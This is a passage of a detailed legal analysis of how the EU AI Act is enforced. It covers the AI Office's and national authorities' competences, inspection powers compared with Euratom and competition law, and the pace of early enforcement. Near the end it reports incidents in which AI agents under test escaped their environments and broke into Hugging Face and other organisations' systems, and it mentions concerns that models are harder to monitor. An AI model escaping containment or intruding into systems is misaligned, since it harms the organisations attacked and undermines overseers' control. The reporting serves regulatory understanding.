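The second group consists of AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine, regardless of who developed the model. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission already supervises them under that act, and the preamble gives consistency between the two laws as a reason for the change. It also makes the platform's own risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act the starting point for assessing the AI system,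 though the AI Office can still investigate a breach of the AI Act afterwards.

None of the exceptions applies to this second group. A tool that helps judges research the law would come under a national authority if a model developer sold it separately, but under the AI Office if the tool were part of a very large search engine. Nothing in the preamble suggests that the legislators wanted this result.

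The AI Office supervises the providers of the systems in both groups. It supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking. A model developer that screens job applicants with its own tool therefore deals only with the AI Office, while a hospital that buys the same tool remains under national supervision.

The AI Office has the same powers over these systems as a national market surveillance authority, and some others. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, it can ask for information by simple request or binding decision. A company may decline to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. The AI Office can also order a company to give access to a system, explain how it works and preserve data. It may also inspect business premises, a power that Articles 91 to 93 do not mention for models.

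The fines also differ between systems and models. For systems, *Article 75c* applies the Act's general penalties, which reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. Small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two amounts, but this rule does not cover breaches by model providers. The start-up with a turnover of €10 million could therefore be fined at most €300,000 for an ordinary breach concerning its chatbot, but up to €15 million for one concerning its model.

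The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate over an AI system, of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties for model providers but gives the Commission no express power to impose them.

Some high-risk systems need an outside assessment before they go on sale. For systems it oversees, the AI Office is responsible for this assessment but must delegate the work to notified bodies, the testing organisations that member states designate. The provider pays for the assessment.

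### What the AI Omnibus changed, and when the rules apply

The AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to apply. It postponed these duties by 16 months for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and by a year for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council listed late technical standards and the delays in national governance among the reasons.

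| Date | What starts to apply | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First prohibitions, such as social scoring | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems in its charge |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models | The Commission, with powers since 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI system | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems in its charge |
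| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems for sexual images of real people without consent and for child sexual abuse material | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems in its charge |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for sensitive uses | Mostly national authorities |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | National authorities, except for systems in very large platforms and search engines |

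The postponement affects the AI Office less than national authorities, which will have no high-risk duties to enforce until December 2027. For now, national authorities mainly enforce the prohibitions and the transparency duties, while the AI Office can already enforce all the duties for new models.

Many older systems will stay outside the high-risk rules even after those dates. A system already on the market comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling copies of the same type and model. A recruitment tool that a firm launches in November 2027 could therefore escape duties that would apply to an identical tool that a competitor launches in January 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

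The new ban on sexual images shows how enforcement is divided. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system made to produce such images, or one that lacks adequate safeguards when they are a foreseeable and repeatable result. The AI Office would take the case if a model developer's own image generator had this fault, while a national authority would handle a small company selling a "nudification" app built on someone else's model.

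Other amendments reduce what the enforcers have to check. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Firms must support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

Most of the Act no longer applies to machinery. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery regulation by 2 August 2028, and the authorities that enforce that regulation will check compliance. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where other product laws already give equal protection, so that the matching duties in the AI Act can stop applying.

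The amended Act also requires adequate resources for the AI Office, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it does not guarantee a specific budget or number of staff.

### How the two levels work together

A national authority may suspect a breach in a system that only the AI Office can investigate. Suppose the Danish authority receives complaints about a model developer's chatbot. It can use Denmark's single point of contact to send the AI Office a reasoned request that names the company, describes the facts and cites the rules in question. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request. It must say within four months whether it will use its powers, and give its reasons if it will not.

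The deadline covers only that first answer. The AI Office has no deadline for finishing an investigation, though it must keep the Danish authority informed of major developments. If the Office declines to act, Article 75 does not let Denmark take over the case. The amendments also contain a second route, under which an authority needs only a "reason to suspect" a breach but has no right to an answer within four months. The amendments do not explain why there are two routes.

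National authorities can get information about models from the AI Office. For example, a Spanish authority investigating a recruitment tool may need to know how the underlying model, which belongs to an American company, was trained or tested. The authority must first make all appropriate efforts to get this information itself. If it fails, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply the relevant information within 30 days.

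The AI Office decides what is relevant, so the Spanish authority cannot be sure of seeing everything it asked for. The 30-day deadline may also be hard to meet if the AI Office must first request the documents from the developer. Even so, this route could save a national authority a long dispute with a company on another continent.

National authorities and the AI Office also work together on general-purpose systems that people can use directly for a high-risk purpose, such as a chatbot that can grade exams. If a national authority has sufficient reason to think such a system breaks the rules, it must evaluate it with the AI Office and inform the other authorities.

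National authorities also have to help the AI Office with its cases, and can investigate on its behalf in their own territory under national law. Providers report serious incidents to the AI Office when they involve high-risk systems it supervises. The Office then passes the information to the authority of the country where the provider or its representative is based. Before the AI Office bans or withdraws a system, it has to notify the authority of each market concerned, but it does not need their consent.

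People affected by an AI system can also complain. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the AI Office has an online tool for complaints about the systems it oversees. It tells people if their complaint falls outside its remit. This is useful because users can rarely tell which company developed the model behind a product.

### Five cases

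The table applies the rules to five products. It names the enforcer for the provider.

| Product | Enforcer | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | The Commission, through the AI Office | Article 88 |
| The developer's own chatbot, built on that model | The AI Office | Article 75 |
| Another firm's recruitment tool, built on that model | A national market surveillance authority | Article 74 |
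| A medical device made by the model's developer | Normally the national authority for medical devices | Article 74 and the product exception in Article 75 |
| A police biometric system made by a specialist firm | The national data protection authority or an equivalent body | Article 74 |

The AI Office enforces different rules for the first two products. It uses its powers under Articles 91 to 93 if the developer's documentation of the model is incomplete, and its powers under Article 75a if the chatbot fails to tell users that they are talking to a machine. One investigation could involve both sets of powers, which the staff would have to keep separate.

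National authorities supervise both the seller of the recruitment tool and the employer, as in the earlier example of the Spanish firm. If the model's developer sold its own recruitment tool, the AI Office would supervise that tool, so two competing products that do the same job could have different enforcers. The AI Office would also supervise the first tool if that tool became part of a very large platform, such as a professional network.

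National authorities still oversee the medical device even though one company developed both the model and the device. The doctors and engineers who assess such devices already work with these authorities and with notified bodies. The company must deal with the AI Office about its model and with the device authority about its product, and both may ask for some of the same test results.

Supervising the police system is simple if its maker is a specialist firm that has no general-purpose model of its own. The data protection authority, or the equivalent body, then supervises both the firm and the police force that uses the system. Supervision is much harder if a model developer builds the system on its own model.

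In that case the AI Office would normally supervise the developer, and the exception for law enforcement may not apply. It covers systems "provided by" law enforcement authorities, while here a company is the provider and the police are the deployer. Read literally, the exception would matter only if a police force, or an organisation in the same undertaking, had developed its own general-purpose model, so it would have almost no effect.

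The drafting of the exception for police, border and financial systems is another problem. The exception applies "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", but Article 74(6) deals only with financial institutions, and the rule for the police is in Article 74(8). The condition is most sensibly read as limiting only the financial exception, since Article 74(8) and the aim stated in the preamble both support national supervision of police systems. But a preamble cannot override the words of an article, so the developer could dispute the competence of whichever authority acted first. The police force would remain under national supervision either way.

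The Act lists justice and democratic processes under one heading of high-risk uses, but the exception covers only the administration of justice. A model developer's tool for influencing how people vote would therefore come under the AI Office. According to PPC Land, the AI Office's complaints page excludes the whole heading, so complaints about such a tool could go to the wrong place.

### Where the boundary is unclear

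Much depends on the meaning of "undertaking", which the amendments do not define. In EU competition law, it means an economic unit, which can consist of several companies. The Court of Justice presumes that a parent company controls a subsidiary if it owns all or nearly all of the shares. If the same meaning applies here, a developer and its wholly owned product company are clearly part of the same undertaking.

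Partial ownership is harder to classify. Suppose a software company owns 30% of a model developer, has a seat on its board and builds an office assistant on its model. Competition lawyers would ask whether the software company has decisive influence over the developer's conduct, which takes detailed evidence about voting rights and contracts. If it does, the AI Office is responsible for the assistant; otherwise the national authorities are. Article 75 also has no rule for an investigation already under way when an acquisition changes which authority is responsible.

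It can also be unclear who developed the model. Many firms take an existing model and train it further. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat such a firm as the provider of a new general-purpose model if the further training uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. A recruitment company that exceeded this threshold would be the provider of both the model and the system, and supervision of its tool would move from a national authority to the AI Office. Few firms do this much additional training on the largest models, but it is quite possible with small ones.

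AI agents raise both problems and add another. An agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites, writing emails and making bookings. The AI Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" in an annex, among the emerging technologies for which notified bodies can seek designation. The annex does not assign supervision of agents to anyone, so under the ordinary rules the AI Office supervises agents that developers build on their own models, and national authorities supervise most others.

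Many agents use more than one model. A company might use its own general-purpose model to plan a task and a competitor's model to write the code. Article 75 refers to systems where the same provider developed "the model and the system", but does not specify whether this includes a system whose provider developed only one of its models.

An agent's purpose can also change after it is sold. Suppose the Dutch hospital from the earlier example buys a general office agent from a model developer and sets it up to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk can become its provider. The hospital would then replace the developer as the provider of that system, and because the two belong to different undertakings, enforcement would pass from the AI Office to the Dutch authority.

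The developer must then give the hospital documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its agent into a high-risk system. Many developers may well include this restriction in their terms, and the Dutch authority would then depend on the AI Office for information about the model. How much a customer must do to change an agent's purpose is also unsettled. If written instructions are enough, the hospital could move supervision of the agent from the AI Office to the Dutch authority without changing any code.

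## What happens when a firm or a government refuses an inspection?

Under the Euratom Treaty, the Commission can ask the President of the Court of Justice to order an inspection, and the President must decide within three days. Under the AI Act, the AI Office relies on national police to overcome a refusal and may first need a national judge's permission. This procedure applies only to AI systems. If the provider of a general-purpose model refuses access, the Commission can fine it or restrict the model, but the Act does not expressly let officials force access.

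### Refusal at a nuclear plant

Suppose the fuel factory described earlier shows inspectors its finished assemblies, as on any routine visit, but refuses to open a store of uranium powder. Article 81, in the European Union's consolidated text of the treaty, limits the inspectors' access to what safeguards require. The factory could therefore object to an inspection of its canteen, which has nothing to do with uranium, but it could not object to an inspection on the grounds that nobody suspects it of wrongdoing.

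Euratom inspectors cannot force their way into a site. The Commission must apply to the President of the Court of Justice for an order, which the President must grant or refuse within three days. If waiting would be dangerous, for example because the operator could move nuclear material overnight, the Commission can issue the order itself and submit it to the President for approval afterwards. Either way, the national authorities must then ensure that the inspectors can enter the places named in the order. While Britain belonged to Euratom, for instance, the High Court could register such an order and direct anyone to comply with it.

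The three-day limit covers only the President's decision, not the time the Commission needs to prepare its application or the time national authorities need to carry out the order. Still, one judge handles refusals from every member state under the same deadline, and in an emergency the inspection can begin before a judge has seen the case.

Article 81 does not specify what the President should examine. Euratom's inspectors do not need to suspect wrongdoing to visit a plant, so the Commission presumably has to show only that someone opposed the inspection and that safeguards require access to the place.

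A government can also obstruct an inspection. Its officials might delay the inspectors they are escorting, or its police might fail to carry out an inspection order. The Euratom Treaty forbids both, and the Commission can respond with the fast procedure in Article 82. It started that procedure against the United Kingdom over Sellafield.

The Commission can use the sanctions in Article 83 against the operator. An appeal normally suspends these sanctions, so the Commission asked the European Court of Justice for immediate enforcement of its Lingen decision.

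### Refusal at an AI company

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a developer's chatbot, built on the developer's own model, breaks one of the AI Act's prohibitions. It wants to search the company's Dublin office. Article 75a of the amended Act, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, sets out the steps.

Before inspecting a company, the AI Office must inform the market surveillance authority of the country where the company or its legal representative is based, but that authority cannot veto the inspection. The company has no right to advance warning. The AI Office only has to state the purpose of the inspection, the possible fines and the company's right to go to the Court of Justice when the inspection takes place. The EU's general market surveillance regulation, on which Article 75a builds, allows unannounced visits.

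The AI Office may have to inform an authority in one country when it needs help from another. If a company has its seat in Ireland and a data centre in Finland, the Office has to inform the Irish authority but would need the Finnish police to get into the data centre. Officials would no doubt contact both countries, though the article requires them to inform only the Irish authority.

The officials can enter any business premises, land or property of the company in the Union. Unlike in competition cases, they cannot enter private homes. Once inside, they may examine and copy books and data on any medium, question staff, record their answers and seal rooms.

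If the company keeps the officials out, the national authority must help them, with the police if necessary. The AI Office can also impose the daily penalties described earlier. A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion takes in about €55 million a day, so at 5% of daily turnover the penalty could reach €2.7 million for each day of refusal. At that rate, the penalties would take 219 days to reach €600 million, the highest single fine for such a company in this kind of case.

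The drafting gives a company two possible arguments against these payments. Daily penalties apply to an inspection "ordered by a decision", so a company could contest them if there was no formal decision, and the AI Office would be wise to adopt one before every visit. The articles on fines also refer to different limits. Under Article 75a, inspectors warn the company about the fines in Article 99(5), which are for false or misleading information and reach €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. Under Article 75c, refusal itself falls under Article 99(4), where the limit is €15 million or 3%. A company that received the higher fine could complain that the inspectors had mentioned only the lower one.

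An uncooperative government is a bigger problem for the AI Office than for Euratom. The amendments oblige national authorities to assist with inspections, but if a government refuses, the AI Office cannot get an order from a judge in Luxembourg within three days. The Commission would have to bring an ordinary case against the member state, starting with formal warnings, which would give the company plenty of time to rearrange its files. In a country that has been slow to name its authority, the AI Office may also have nobody to contact.

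When an investigation involves a public body's data or AI system, the AI Act requires the relevant national authority to assist the AI Office. Euratom has a similar rule on escorts, but it also says they must not delay the inspectors. The AI Act has only a general duty to cooperate actively, so a national authority that wanted to protect a ministry could probably slow the investigation without openly refusing.

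### What the national judge may review

Some countries require a judge's permission before officials enter business premises against the owner's will. In those countries, the AI Office must apply for permission, and may do so in advance if it expects to be refused entry. The judge checks that the coercive measures in the AI Office's inspection decision are neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge can ask the AI Office why it suspects an infringement, how serious the infringement would be and how the company is involved, but cannot decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand documents from the AI Office's file. Only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the decision is legal.

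These limits come from competition law. While the member states were negotiating the amendments, Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* described the proposed inspection powers as comparable to those in competition law. Two competition judgments are therefore the best guide to how Article 75a will work.

The older case is *Hoechst v Commission*, which the Court of Justice of the European Communities decided in 1989. In January 1987 the Commission suspected several plastics producers of fixing prices and sharing out deliveries. Hoechst, a German chemicals company, turned its inspectors away three times in four days, arguing that they were attempting an unlawful search. On 3 February the Commission imposed a penalty of 1,000 ecus, the forerunner of the euro, for each day of delay. Nine days later a Frankfurt court refused to give the German cartel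 office a search warrant because the office had presented no facts to support the suspicion.

The same court issued a warrant on 31 March, and the search began on 2 April, 72 days after the first refusal. The penalty came to 55,000 ecus, a trivial sum for a company of Hoechst's size. During those ten weeks, Hoechst could have destroyed evidence if it had wanted to. The AI Act's penalties grow with turnover, so the same delay would cost the developer in the example up to about €200 million.

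The Court sided with the Commission, but it also limited what inspectors can do alone. They may enter offices, ask for documents and have staff show them the contents of a cupboard. They may look for things they could not identify in advance, since otherwise they would find only what they already knew about. If the company resists, they may not use force or search without the management's permission unless they involve the national authorities, who follow national procedure. The national judge can check that the Commission's decision is authentic and that the use of force is not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot overrule the Commission on whether the inspection is needed.

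The *Hoechst* judgment did not settle how much the judge is entitled to know. The question came up again after a much faster search. On 14 September 1998, a judge in Lille authorised entry to the premises of Roquette Frères, a French company that the Commission suspected of belonging to a cartel. The judge had received the application that day, with little more than the Commission's decision and the *Hoechst* judgment. The inspectors arrived two days later. The company cooperated, but argued afterwards that the judge should have seen some evidence.

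The European Court of Human Rights had since extended the protection of the home to some business premises, so the Court of Justice of the European Communities gave the national judge a clearer role in *Roquette Frères* (2002). The Commission must explain its suspicion in enough detail to show reasonable grounds. It does not have to hand over the evidence, because sending files to national authorities could expose informants and delay simultaneous searches in several countries. In this case, its detailed account of secret meetings between competitors was enough.

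The judge must also weigh the search against the suspected offence. They may refuse permission if the infringement is so minor, the company's part in it so small or the evidence so marginal that a forced search would be plainly disproportionate. If the Commission asks for permission in advance, it needs some reason to expect resistance or concealment of evidence.

A court applying these principles to AI would probably allow a forced search over a suspected breach of a prohibition, but might not allow one over a chatbot that had failed for a few days to tell users it was a machine. The principles also give the AI Office a practical reason to explain itself fully the first time. Much of the delay in *Hoechst* arose because the Frankfurt court had no facts and refused a warrant.

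The need to show grounds for suspicion matters more for verification, which is meant to include companies that nobody suspects. Article 75a lets the AI Office use its powers without a complaint and before it opens an investigation, so it could try to make random visits. But if a company with a clean record refused a visit, the AI Office would have little to tell a judge who asked why it suspected the company. It could still threaten a fine, which a court might uphold, but forced entry would be much harder to justify. Euratom, by contrast, can obtain an order for a routine check.

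The AI Office cannot avoid going to a judge by relying on another power. According to the preamble, where the amendments specify how the Office may use a power, it may not escape those conditions by using a related general power of market surveillance authorities.

### Why a model is different from a system

Article 75a applies only to the AI systems that Article 75(1) assigns to the AI Office. These do not include general-purpose models, although the same office supervises both and one company often makes both. For a model, the Commission has to rely on Articles 91 and 92, neither of which mentions entering premises, police or a national judge.

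The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 makes up for some of this by defining access to a model very broadly. A decision requesting access can cover:

- the model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training and that determine its behaviour;
- its source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts it;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while using the model;
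- every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

Employee-level access is valuable because the public version of a model usually has filters around it. An evaluator who can use only that version may be unable to tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or a filter is hiding it. The Commission can also set minimum speeds and capacity for the connection, so a provider cannot technically comply by offering one so slow that testing takes months.

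The Commission may require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. Otherwise, the provider could use the logs to learn which tests the Commission runs and train the next version to pass them. But switching off the logs makes the provider less likely to notice if an evaluator copies the weights or an intruder uses the evaluator's account. Although outside experts must keep the information secure, a provider worried about theft could reasonably object to switching off the logs.

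On paper, this access goes deeper than a search of an office would, but the Commission has no way to take it by force. "Access to the infrastructure" could mean a remote connection or a visit to a data centre, and the regulation does not specify which. The regulation implements Article 92, which covers access to the model through technical means, so a provider could argue that an implementing regulation cannot add a right to enter buildings.

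If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101. The regulation mentions periodic penalty payments when it sets time limits, but neither it nor Article 101 expressly authorises the Commission to impose them. A provider that keeps refusing an inspection of its model may therefore face one large fine, whereas it would have to pay for each day it refused an inspection of its chatbot. If the danger lies in the model, the daily penalty should apply to the model instead.

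A provider would gain little by stalling. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, starting when the conduct ends. Each request for information or access restarts the period, up to a maximum of ten years, and time spent in court does not count. The provider may ask for a longer deadline, but it must give reasons, and the Commission considers whether an extension would harm the investigation. The provider may also object to an outside expert it considers unqualified or biased, but the regulation does not suspend the evaluation in the meantime.

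Interim measures are the quickest response, but a refusal alone would not justify them, because the Commission must also show an urgent risk of serious damage. That may be difficult if the provider is withholding the evidence that would reveal the risk. The regulation provides for these measures "before opening proceedings" and does not mention them afterwards, so the Commission could weaken its position by opening a case too early.

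Under Article 75a, the AI Office can use what it collects in an inspection of a chatbot for the purposes of the whole Act, including the rules on the model behind the chatbot. But in *Roquette Frères* the Court repeated an older principle that the Commission cannot rely on evidence unrelated to the stated subject of an inspection. An inspection about missing labels on the chatbot's images could hardly support a case about the model's copyright policy. The link would be much stronger if the inspectors were looking into dangerous answers that came from the model itself.

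### When the developer and its computers are outside the Union

Inspectors have the power to enter premises only within the Union, and many of the largest developers have their headquarters and computers outside it. Inspectors at a Dublin sales office might find contracts and emails but no model weights.

Inspectors can get access to data more easily than to buildings. In 2024 the Commission inspected the Dutch and Polish subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, to investigate possible foreign subsidies. When it asked for employees' mailboxes, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for foreign subsidies*, Nuctech replied that the emails were on its parent company's servers in China and that handing them over would break Chinese law.

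The EU's General Court rejected Nuctech's request to suspend the inspection decision. The order confirmed that the Commission must have access to the information of a company like Nuctech even if it is on servers outside the EU, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *Court Order Highlights the European Commission’s Extensive “Dawn Raid” Powers*. Skadden's *EU Court Upholds Commission’s Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (2024) notes that the judge saw no evidence that the subsidiaries were unable to reach the data.

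The Court of Justice then rejected Nuctech's appeal, according to Reuters' *Chinese security firm Nuctech loses appeal against EU inspection*. These rulings concerned suspension and did not decide whether the inspection was lawful. The General Court heard the main case only in April 2026, according to *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026) by VBB, which represented Nuctech.

A month after that hearing, China's Ministry of Justice forbade anyone to carry out the Commission's demand or help with it. This was the first use of a new Chinese regulation against foreign jurisdiction (Cleary Gottlieb, *China Designates EC FSR Measures during EC Investigation of Nuctech as “Unjustified*, 2026). Nuctech must now break either EU or Chinese law unless the ministry grants it an exemption, according to Mei (*China’s Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU’s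 Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*, 2026). Mei expects the Commission to disregard the ban, since a foreign government's ban does not excuse a company from complying with EU law. The Commission could fine Nuctech and draw unfavourable conclusions from its silence, but it still would not have the emails.

An AI developer might be better placed than Nuctech to resist an inspection. Companies have good security reasons to give only a few employees access to the weights of their best models, and those employees may all work in California. The European subsidiary could then truthfully say that it cannot access the weights. The Commission can avoid this problem by sending its request directly to the provider, which must comply wherever it is based if its model is on the EU market. But the Commission cannot send anyone to collect the information, and another government could forbid the company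 to provide it, as China did.

After a refusal, the Commission has three means of pressure. One is a fine, which the Commission can reliably collect only from a company that has assets in Europe or wants to keep doing business there.

Restricting the model on the EU market is a stronger measure than a fine, because the Commission can order it without inspecting a laboratory. Suppose a developer earns €2 billion of its €20 billion annual turnover in the EU. The maximum fine would cost it €600 million once, while losing the EU market would cost it €2 billion a year. A developer of the same size that earns only 1% of its turnover in the EU would lose €200 million a year, and might prefer to leave the market.

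A restriction also hurts European customers, who would have to replace the model in their products. It has little effect on weights that people have already downloaded, and none on a model that the developer uses only for its own research and has never placed on the EU market.

The third is the representative in the EU whom most foreign providers must appoint in writing before releasing a model there. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years, answers the AI Office's questions and cooperates with it. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must end the arrangement and inform the AI Office.

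The representative gives the Commission an address and a set of documents inside the Union, but no access to the model. The representative's resignation would be a useful warning, but it would also leave the provider without a representative, a breach the Commission can order it to correct.

The AI Act could discourage refusal by letting the Commission draw unfavourable conclusions when a provider withholds evidence, as Mei says it can in subsidy cases, but neither Article 75a nor Articles 91 to 93 contain such a rule. Euratom has less need of one, because the uranium it checks is in a plant on a member state's territory and the operator cannot send it abroad electronically.

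The table compares the three procedures.

| | Nuclear material: Euratom Article 81 | AI systems: AI Act Article 75a | General-purpose models: AI Act Articles 91 and 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Routine check; no suspicion needed | AI Office's initiative or a complaint; grounds for suspicion if a judge must approve force | Need to assess compliance or investigate systemic risk |
| Notice | State consulted once per inspector; operator has no right to notice | National authority informed beforehand; company informed at the inspection | Written request with a deadline |
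| Place | Relevant sites in member states | Business premises, land and property in the Union | No express right of entry; technical access to the model |
| Object | Nuclear material, records and staff | AI system, books, data and staff | Documents, weights, source code and hosting infrastructure |
| Judge | President of the Court of Justice, within three days; afterwards in an emergency | National judge where national law requires one; Court of Justice for legality | No prior approval; Court of Justice afterwards |
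| Coercion | National authorities must secure access; Article 83 sanctions | National police; fines and daily penalties | Fines and market restriction; no forced entry |

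## Which arrangement acts faster?

Central enforcement of the AI Act has started sooner than national enforcement, but the record of other EU laws gives little reason to expect central authorities to reach final decisions faster. Overall speed depends on how long it takes to set up an authority, how long the authority takes to learn of a problem, and how long it then takes to reach a binding decision.

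### Setting up the authorities

The Commission created the AI Office in January 2024, about six months before the AI Act entered into force. Because the office belongs to the Commission, no national parliament had to pass a law first. The EU's legislators then delayed the office's power to enforce model providers' duties until 2 August 2026, a year after those duties began.

The office used that year to prepare. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff and the providers discussed how to assess and reduce the risks of the most advanced models. The office still prefers these dialogues, but may use its formal powers where the talks are not enough.

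Only seven member states (Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) had a single point of contact on the Commission's list in September 2025, a month after the deadline for naming their authorities, according to Newswav's *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance*. In March 2026, Marcelin counted eight for the European Parliament's research service.

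The Commission gave no newer total when it announced the start of enforcement on 30 July 2026. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says only that effective enforcement will also depend on member states properly designating their authorities and giving them enough resources. The news from individual countries is mixed. Germany was not on the September list, but its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, now describes its role in *Single Point of Contact*. On 6 August 2026, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had still not designated its national supervisor. Denmark had passed a law in May 2025 naming authorities for the Act's prohibitions, so the gap probably concerned the transparency duties that had just begun.

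The AI Office and the other member states need a country's contact point to send and receive cases, so a missing one slows cooperation even where a competent regulator exists.

The European Commission warns in *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* that it can take a government that misses a deadline to court. Such a case can last for years, so it is a slow remedy for delay.

National delays have so far prevented little enforcement, because the high-risk duties have not yet begun. But the delays helped cause those duties to be postponed, even in the countries that were ready.

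### Learning of a problem

The AI Office faced its first big test before it had any powers. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, called it the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation.

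*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found three in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems. Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other, and the models could reach the internet when they should have been isolated. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, told the affected organisations on 27 July and informed the public on 30 July.

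Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both providers had privately informed them of the incidents before the public learned of them, according to a report carried by Euronext. The officials also said they might follow up more formally.

A single European supervisor helped at this stage, because each company had one office to call. But the Commission depended on the companies to notice what their models had done, and Anthropic noticed only after searching through old test runs. The code of practice that both companies have signed asks for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of the provider becoming aware of it.

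Nuclear operators report to Euratom every month even if nothing has changed, so a missing report is itself a warning. But AI developers report incidents only when they find them, so the AI Office cannot tell whether a silent developer has had no incidents or has not looked for them. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article, members of the Act's Scientific Panel raised concerns in October that many incidents go unreported.

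National authorities also learn about incidents from the victims. EU data protection law requires an organisation to report most leaks of personal data to its national authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. A German company hacked by an AI agent would therefore probably contact a German authority first, perhaps without knowing which model was responsible. Its report could reveal an incident that the developer had missed, provided the national authority passed it on to the AI Office.

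### The AI Office's first requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler says the letters were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties. Mätzler's firm represents providers in the EU, so he saw their side of the change from cooperative talks to formal questions.

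Two days later, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*. With so many recipients, the August letters look more like a general check of the industry than a response to the two incidents.

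By early October, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting. The European Commission says the meeting covered incidents in which developers lost control of models, how far people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI.

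Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One of the requests' three topics was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Five days later, in Dublin, she said the other two were external evaluation and monitoring how people use the models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that she did not name any company there.

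Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on the day of the Dublin speech, identified the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic. It reported that the AI Office had sent them requests because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates these requests to October. Faisal gives the date as 14 October, but that is the date of the speech, in which Virkkunen spoke of requests already sent.

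The Commission had more questions in November, according to a Commission spokesperson in a report by the news site Rapporteur, cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how the providers had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies.

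Some parts of this account are better supported than others. The Commission has confirmed the panel's meeting, the subjects of its requests and, through its spokespeople, that it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic and received replies. Its reported dissatisfaction with the voluntary documents comes from Euronews, and the reported plan to open formal proceedings comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Euronews also wrote that the EU was "investigating" the two companies, which fairly describes the questions but does not mean that the Commission had opened a formal case.

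The first general requests went out 24 days after the officials' briefing of 31 July. By 4 December, 126 days after the briefing, the Commission had not opened proceedings or announced an order or a fine. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had called for early use of the new powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Four months is early for a case this difficult, but it is a long time for the technology, since developers may release several new models while the Commission reads their answers about the old ones.

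### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The Commission may have to show that the AI Act applies before deciding whether OpenAI or Anthropic broke it. Both incidents happened during tests, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service.

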